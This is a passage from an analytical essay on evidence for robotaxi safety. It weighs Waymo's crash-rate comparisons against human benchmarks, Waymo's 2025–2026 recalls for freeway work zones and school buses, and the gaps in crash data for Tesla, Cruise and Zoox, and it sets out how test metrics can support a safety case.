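The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The total could mislead because Los Angeles supplied 41 per cent of the human miles but only 10 per cent of Waymo's. Applying each area's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affects the overall comparison.

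The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters much more. Waymo filed 372 reports of driverless crashes that met the study's other conditions. Counting them all would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers coded as a definite "yes" would give 0.5. Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

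That seems unlikely. Teoh and colleagues searched the reports for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 per cent of the crashes coded "yes" and 16 per cent of those coded "no". If 16 per cent of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes were added back, its rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44 per cent below the human rate.

### Choosing the human benchmark

About half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Institute's researchers therefore excluded automated-car crashes that people would probably not have reported. Waymo's analysts keep every reported injury in their count and raise the human injury rate to allow for the missing reports.

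Waymo's record is also longer. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five areas, including Atlanta. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury than its human benchmark, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death.

The Institute and Waymo report similar reductions in injury crashes, 81 and 82 per cent, but they disagree about how often human drivers have such crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the Institute's is 1.27. Correcting the Institute's figure for unreported injuries would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the counties it serves and gave more weight to the districts where its cars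 drive most.

Waymo's method is reasonable, since a taxi spends much of its time on crowded streets, where human drivers also crash more often. But it is also the kind of choice that Koopman warned about, because a company gains from a high human benchmark. A stricter test compares Waymo's own, broader count of its injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, with the Institute's lower human rate of 1.49. This is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that human drivers might never report, and the two figures cover different periods. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower overall and 47 per cent lower in San Francisco, although the size of its advantage changes a good deal with the benchmark.

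Empty cars may also account for part of the reduction in injuries. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the Institute's study, nobody was inside the Waymo, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars cannot explain the fall in airbag crashes.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. In the Institute's data, driverless Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40 per cent less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so chance could explain that difference. In Waymo's longer record, 88 of roughly 180 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. These were 48 per cent below the benchmark, while collisions at intersections were 96 per cent below it. A car has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind,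 though it can help by braking when other drivers expect it to.

Both comparisons use the average driver, so neither shows that Waymo meets the British "careful and competent" standard. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. It also says it relies on its safety case, not its crash comparison, to settle whether the cars are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues likewise write that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

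Waymo's figures have been stable as the fleet has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo's 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo put the reduction in serious or fatal crashes at 92 per cent at 170 million miles and 94 per cent at 220 million. Each analysis includes the miles from the one before, so the later figures do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

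### What the mileage shows about deaths

No operator reported a fatal crash involving a highly automated car between July 2021 and December 2024. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because average drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would also have no fatal crashes about a third of the time. In the police data that the Institute used, 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which gives an expected 1.1 or so over 50 million miles. The rate of 2.2 is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars twice.

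By June 2026, Waymo's mileage was more than five times as large, and at the same human rate it would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo reports deaths only in a combined category with serious injuries. Its published rates imply three crashes in that category, compared with about 58 for the human benchmark, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The count covers only surface streets and omits any crash for which Waymo could not obtain the police report.

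The conclusion about deaths depends on how many of those three were fatal. If none were, the record would be strong evidence of a lower death rate, since average drivers would do that well by chance only about once in 400 times. If all three were, average drivers would do as well about 15 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because the human rate covers four metropolitan areas up to 2024 and Waymo's mix of cities has changed. The count also ignores fault, so it would include a crash in which a speeding driver hits a Waymo stopped at a red light and dies.

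Waymo says that it doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately, but it offers two reasons for optimism. Its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first argument is plausible, but it covers only the ways people cause fatal crashes, and the software might cause them in ways that a sober person wouldn't. The second is open to the usual doubts about whether simulated people and cars behave like real ones.

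### Failures that leave no crash behind

Under American law, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall, even if it can fix the cars with a software update. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, for faults that barely affect a crash rate.

The most serious faults involved freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, updated the software and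 began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Despite the fix, Waymos were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the later recall documents reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One car also tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November, after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Its new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

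Waymo says the eleven autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but that is a small sample. Even if the incidents were independent, they could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a collision risk above about 24 per cent per incident. They were probably not independent, because thousands of cars run the same software, and if one car mishandles a closure, the next six may too. When seven human drivers enter a closed lane on one day, they have usually made separate mistakes or followed each other. Seven Waymos may all have made the same mistake, and a construction crew would face all seven cars.

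None of this could show up in the published comparisons, because both the Institute and Waymo exclude freeways. The crash record and the freeway ban do not conflict in that respect, because they concern different operational design domains.

School buses are a different case, because Waymos meet them on the ordinary streets that the crash comparisons cover. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how Waymo's cars came to break this rule. The software had long included a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on while children might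 still be crossing.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, validated a fix and installed it on every affected car by 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations, according to a message to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations.

The violations continued after the update, even though it had passed Waymo's own validation. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review in November 2026 whether the recall had fixed the problem, and that the agency said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update.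 The review is meant to establish whether the later incidents have a different cause.

Two other recalls concern situations that cars encounter less often. In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted the operating domain while it worked on a lasting remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. The second recall of November 2026 covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed that fault in software when it filed the notice.

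Crash counts can also omit important details of the crashes they include. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries. The crash appears in the statistics as one injury crash. NHTSA opened an investigation, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing them, but the count cannot show whether the Waymo slowed enough.

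Waymo's defenders can answer that people also pass school buses illegally and drive into roadworks by mistake, probably in large numbers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. Even if Waymo's cars did better than people, that would not excuse leaving a known fault in place. California's order dealt with one such fault while Waymo's cars kept running on city streets.

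### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

NHTSA's crash reports cover every operator, but operators don't have to report how far their cars drive. Without that distance, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

The Institute's researchers found 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, that people would probably or possibly have reported, nearly all in 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The researchers thought that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of the 41 crashes, compared with 10 of Waymo's 64. These shares, 22 and 16 per cent, describe the kinds of crashes the cars had, but they can't be used to compare the companies' crash rates per mile. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10 crashes that met the same test, in driverless and supervised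 operation together, and it also had no published mileage to compare them with.

Supervision is a separate problem because a supervised fleet's crash record reflects both the car and the supervisor. Twenty-five of Waymo's 89 crashes happened outside driverless operation, and the researchers left them out of the crash rate because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation. The same problem will apply to Wayve's London cars as long as a licensed driver sits in them.

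Tesla's robotaxis combine both problems. They began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period covered by the Institute's data, and at first had a Tesla employee on board. Tesla must report their crashes to NHTSA, but the official data don't include supervised or unsupervised mileage, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. By the end of September 2026, the robotaxis had reportedly driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) unsupervised. At the Institute's human rate for Austin, average drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes over that distance. A full list of Tesla's unsupervised crashes, coded in the same way, could therefore reveal a very bad record or provide weak evidence of a good one.

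Two million miles is too little driving to show much about serious injuries. At Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, average drivers would have about 0.3 serious crashes over that distance, so they would have none about 70 per cent of the time. Hand-coding would also require readable accounts of what happened. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the accounts in their study, and some accounts entirely. They recommend that NHTSA forbid complete redaction and require every operator to report its mileage by month, place and mode of operation.

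### How far the record reaches

The evidence indicates that, up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on surface streets in five American metropolitan areas. This result is for the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars, and is an average over many software releases.

The crash record does not show that the tests Waymo used before release can predict crashes. Showing that would require releases with different test scores and enough miles on each to compare their crash rates. By the time of its 170-million-mile analysis, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a release that ran for four weeks would cover about 16 million miles and have about 11 injury crashes at the fleet's average rate. A release that was 30 per cent more dangerous would have about 14, and chance could easily produce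 a difference of three. Releases that failed the tests never reached the road, so nobody knows how often they would have crashed. Researchers are even further from validating return variance or adversarial scores, because Waymo's safety page includes no such scores and the highway policies that He and colleagues scored have no record on public roads.

Waymo argues that its results build confidence in its process for approving new releases and new cities. Its record in Austin supports this. The Institute had data on only two crashes there, but Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. A company that has launched successfully in several cities has earned some trust when it enters a similar one. But the same process approved the return to freeways in June 2026, and by November California had taken Waymo's cars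 off them.

There is less reason to extend that trust to another company's policy than to a Waymo on a freeway. Tesla's cars use a different network and different sensors, and different people approve each release. Evidence that they are as safe as Waymo's would have to come from their own driving record.

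## How metrics can serve in a safety case

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Success rates and adversarial scores can be part of that evidence if the argument states which claims each number supports and which questions remain open.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

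A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk in this city", and divides it into smaller claims until a test report or a calculation can support each one. For example, the evidence that a car stops at red lights might be 50,000 recorded stops. The case also needs an argument that those stops represent the lights the car will meet. The context defines where the claim applies, and might exclude temporary lights at roadworks.

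*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) separates risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument explains how the design prevents or reduces harm, for instance by making the car brake at a red light. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, such as proof that the equipment counting the stops was accurate. A metric that is useful in one kind of argument can be irrelevant to the other.

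The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It calls for an argument that is convincing, understandable and valid for a given use and surroundings. It contains criteria for judging a safety case but, as Loba and colleagues point out, no process for constructing the argument.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety. It covers topics from risk acceptance criteria and validation to field monitoring and change management, and includes an annex on AI. ISO marked the document for revision within eight months of publishing it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Loba and colleagues cite it to support their view that a developer needs a coherent argument as well as a collection of test documents.

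Companies still have a lot of freedom in how they build a safety case. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready for deployment.

### Waymo's release process

Waymo described its method in two papers. One of them, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), divides hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the design of the vehicle and its computers. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to a cyclist, come from how the car drives. Operational hazards, such as an intruder getting into a car, come from running the service. For each class, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are conditions the remaining risk must meet.

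Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a release. Six of them mainly concern driving behaviour:

| Criterion | How Waymo assesses it |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Compares the car with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Compares predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark |
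| Impeded progress | Compares rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars with targets |
| Rules of the road | Tests scenarios and predicts how often the car will break priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Reviews notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Checks how well tests cover situations that could cause serious injury, and how the car performs in them |

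The other six criteria cover system hazards, cybersecurity, requirements verification, software bugs, unresolved risks and field monitoring. The twelve include neither return variance nor performance under a perturbation budget.

The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, so readers can see what Waymo measures but not how strict its thresholds are. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which metrics to use.

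Each method has an owner, who reports on the release under review. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases or led to restrictions. The Board weighs the results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That is probably true, but with qualitative weighing, a good overall collision rate could outweigh a worrying result for cyclists.

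Waymo also assesses the credibility of the case itself. For each method, it has to justify the acceptance criterion and show that the evidence for meeting it is credible. It examines how rigorous the evidence is, how much of the relevant driving it covers, whether the criteria are sufficient together, and whether staff follow the documented processes. Every argument in the case has space for its limitations and for rejected alternatives. The 2023 paper explains this approach but does not include the completed case.

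### One branch: turning left across traffic

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to claim that its policy handles unprotected left turns acceptably in one city. In an unprotected left turn, the car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. To define "acceptably", the company could use a formula from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which applies to each level of injury:

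*k* × λ_system < λ_human

Here λ is the rate of injuries and *k* is a safety factor. If careful human drivers injure someone once in 2 million such turns and the company chooses *k* = 2, the policy must injure someone less than once in 4 million turns. The framework excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so somebody has to decide which collisions to exclude. The company also needs a limit on waiting time, since a car that never turned would meet the injury target.

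The company begins with an adversarial test in simulated traffic, which exposes a crash. The robotaxi is waiting to turn left, and a bus facing it, also waiting to turn left, hides an approaching motorcycle. The robotaxi sets off as soon as the bus moves and hits the motorcycle. The company adds this hazard to the safety case and the scenario to the tests that every later release must pass. After the engineers retrain the policy, the same adversary finds no more crashes, but a different adversary still might.

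The company then measures the success rate of the retrained policy. After 20,000 simulated turns without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one collision in 6,700 turns. Reaching the target of one in 4 million takes 12 million turns without a collision, if the company counts every collision as an injury. A fast simulator can run that many, and the result would be the best evidence available before release. But the bound holds only for the traffic in the simulator. If simulated drivers always brake for a turning car and some real drivers do not, the real collision rate could be much higher.

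The company must also test the right kind of conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers urgent situations in which the car responds to another road user's surprising action. But a robotaxi that turns across an oncoming car's path starts the conflict itself. A perfect score on such tests would therefore be weak evidence that the car avoids the main danger of a left turn, which is one reason Waymo combines them with other methods.

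A runtime safety layer could block the turn unless the car can see far enough along the oncoming lane. If the turn takes four seconds and no vehicle approaches faster than 80 kilometres per hour, 90 metres of visible, empty road is enough. This rule also covers the bus, because the car must wait until the bus no longer blocks its view. The proof fails if the sensors miss a motorcycle in plain sight or if a vehicle approaches at 110 kilometres per hour. The layer is also less useful once the car is halfway across, where stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

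Return variance contributes much less. Low variance across training seeds would support the claim that the company's retraining process tends to produce policies of similar quality. Return variance therefore belongs in a confidence argument rather than the risk argument, because it does nothing to stop the car from hitting a motorcyclist. Engineers should still investigate if returns vary far more at one junction than at the others.

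Finally, the company collects road data from 40,000 real left turns supervised by test drivers, and nobody is hurt. This bounds the injury rate only at about one in 13,000 turns, and the drivers may have prevented some crashes. The data are more useful for checking the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicted that the car would pass within two seconds of an oncoming vehicle in 2 of every 1,000 turns, or 80 in total, and the actual number is 84. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary close passes in this city, though it may still be wrong about crashes.

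These pieces of evidence can make up for one another's weaknesses only if they do not share a flaw. Suppose the car's perception often misses dark motorcycles at dusk, while the simulator always gives the policy the exact position of every vehicle. Neither the success rate nor the adversarial test will reveal the problem, and the runtime layer will fail on the road if it uses the same perception. The 40,000 real turns may include only a handful of such cases. Until it has better evidence, the company should restrict its claim to daylight and send the cars on other routes in the evening.

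### Testing slices of conditions

An average over millions of turns can hide how little testing a company has done at dusk. In August 2026, Fabian Hüger of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, proposed a way to make such gaps visible. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, divides test data into "risk slices", such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. Engineers, with optional suggestions from a language model, list the slices and give each one a weight:

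weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Exposure is how plausible the condition is in the places where the car will drive. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. Each image's score is the sum of its slices' weights, and testers examine the highest-scoring images first. They then report their results with how well the data covered each slice.

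Hüger tried this on a small pedestrian detector with 1,000 images from a car's front camera. He selected 200 images at random, 200 with a simple hand-written rule, and 200 by risk score.

| Share of the 200 images | Random | Simple rule | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian possibly hidden by a vehicle | 15% | 12% | 61% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 23.5% | 23% | 83% |
| Night | 0% | 1% | 1% |
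| Glare | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| In a risk slice, with a missed pedestrian | 34% | 35% | 98.5% |

The jump from 34 to 98.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The measure counts a missed pedestrian only if the image belongs to a risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random selection could therefore be expected to score at most about 37 per cent, while every image chosen by risk score was in a slice. The detector also missed more than 95 per cent of the labelled pedestrians in the random selection, so almost any image with people in it would have exposed a failure. Hüger warns that the figures show how productive the audit was and are not unbiased estimates of robustness.

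A more serious weakness is that the tagging relied on the detector's own output to find small, hidden or crowded pedestrians. If the detector found nobody in an image, those slices could not include the image, even if it showed a child stepping out from behind a van. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share failure modes with the detector. Tags from human annotators or another sensor would reduce this problem.

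The most useful part of the protocol is its reporting rule. The risk-based selection contained two night images and none with glare, so it provides almost no evidence about either condition, as Hüger acknowledges. However, he gave glare a lower weight partly because it was rare in the data. This can hide a gap, because a condition that is rare in the data may be common on the road. A fixed minimum number of images for each slice would help, and Hüger suggests such quotas for future work.

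Hüger tested only a single-image detector, but he intends the protocol for driving models as well. For the left-turn claim, slices could include dusk, rain and a motorcycle hidden behind a bus. Suppose only 300 of the company's 12 million simulated turns included a hidden motorcycle, and none of those 300 ended in a collision. The upper bound on the collision rate in that slice would still be about one in 100. The company should report this figure next to the overall bound of one in 4 million, and run more turns with hidden motorcycles before release.

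### Predictions before release and checks afterwards

When Waymo approves a release, it also decides how to deploy it. Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual rollout across the fleet and from city to city, with a limit on total mileage and a share of that mileage for each location. A smaller rollout limits how many people a bad release can hurt before someone notices, though it does not make any individual turn safer. Waymo then compares the cars' performance with the predictions behind the approval. Its field safety team can suspend the service partly or completely.

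The left-turn company could use close passes in the same way. It predicts that its next release will again pass within two seconds of oncoming vehicles in 2 of every 1,000 turns, or about 10 times in the first 5,000. The release has 25 close passes in those turns. If the prediction were correct and the turns independent, a count that high would occur only about once in 20,000 such periods. The company has learned that something is wrong after 5,000 turns, whereas it would need millions of turns to detect a change in the injury rate. Close passes are a useful warning only if they are related to crashes, which the company has to establish separately.

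The company should choose its responses before release, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. For example:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Twice as many close passes as predicted, with chance unlikely | Stop the rollout and return to the previous version |
| An injury in a left turn | Route the whole fleet around unprotected left turns until the review ends |
| Roadworks change a junction | Avoid the junction until tests cover the new layout |
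| Any software update | Repeat the left-turn tests and report the results by slice |

The last row applies even to updates that seem unrelated to left turns. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A company that retests only the feature it meant to change will miss such side effects.

*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of road test, Tesla's "shadow mode", in which a new network runs in customers' cars without controlling them. More than 200 triggers flag likely errors, and Tesla uses the flagged data for retraining. Shadow mode can reveal situations that a small test fleet would seldom meet, but it is a kind of open-loop test, so it cannot detect drift. Ullrich and colleagues add that moving from shadow mode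 to real operation requires a safety argument, and that Tesla had given no further information about it.

Regulators are also looking at faults shared by a whole fleet. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to the new UN rules, including an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A document in the same records lists generating evidence for safety cases among the matters that need further work.

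### Paper safety

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the wider problem as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

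Nancy Leveson is the most prominent critic of safety cases. One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. A team whose job is to show that left turns are safe may run another million easy turns and never think to test one with a motorcycle hidden behind a bus. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

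Leveson has also argued that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". Those accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any system of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

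The usual remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In the left-turn case, "the sensors miss dark motorcycles at dusk" is a defeater. The company has to refute it, fix the problem or narrow the claim. Waymo's spaces for limitations and counter-arguments serve a similar purpose. Waymo also takes the sensible precautions of having safety experts who did not develop its testing methods write the case and having another reviewer check it for bias, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

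Outside assessment can help with this. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. Over several months, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. They found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. By Waymo's account, the audit covered how the company manages and assesses its safety case. In the announcement, Waymo does not say that TÜV SÜD repeated any tests or reached its own conclusion about whether the cars were safe enough.

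The developer's control over the evidence is a harder problem. The developer chooses the simulator, the scenarios and the human benchmark, and an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own procedures will not discover that those choices were favourable. Assessors should therefore be able to choose some of the tests. They could pick slices after the developer has frozen its software, or use their own adversary. The DARRL policy's failures against an adversary from another research team show how much the choice of adversary can change the result.

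A full safety case may also be too long for anyone to check. It can refer to millions of simulated runs, and it often relies on knowledge that outsiders lack. Loba and colleagues recommend a separate part of the argument that explains the system, its operation and the company's terms to outside readers. Even then, assessors will have to sample, perhaps by tracing a few claims about serious hazards back to the raw data. Sampling can miss errors, but it gives the company a reason to keep all its evidence in order.

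Researchers have not settled whether safety cases make systems safer, and Habli and colleagues point out that similar questions apply to many other safety activities. Waymo's experience does not settle the question either. It announced the successful audit the same month it finished installing its first fix for the school-bus fault, which its release process had let through in August. One fault does not show that the process is poor, since outsiders do not know how many dangerous releases it stopped. They could judge the process better if Waymo published its predictions for each release alongside what happened on the road.
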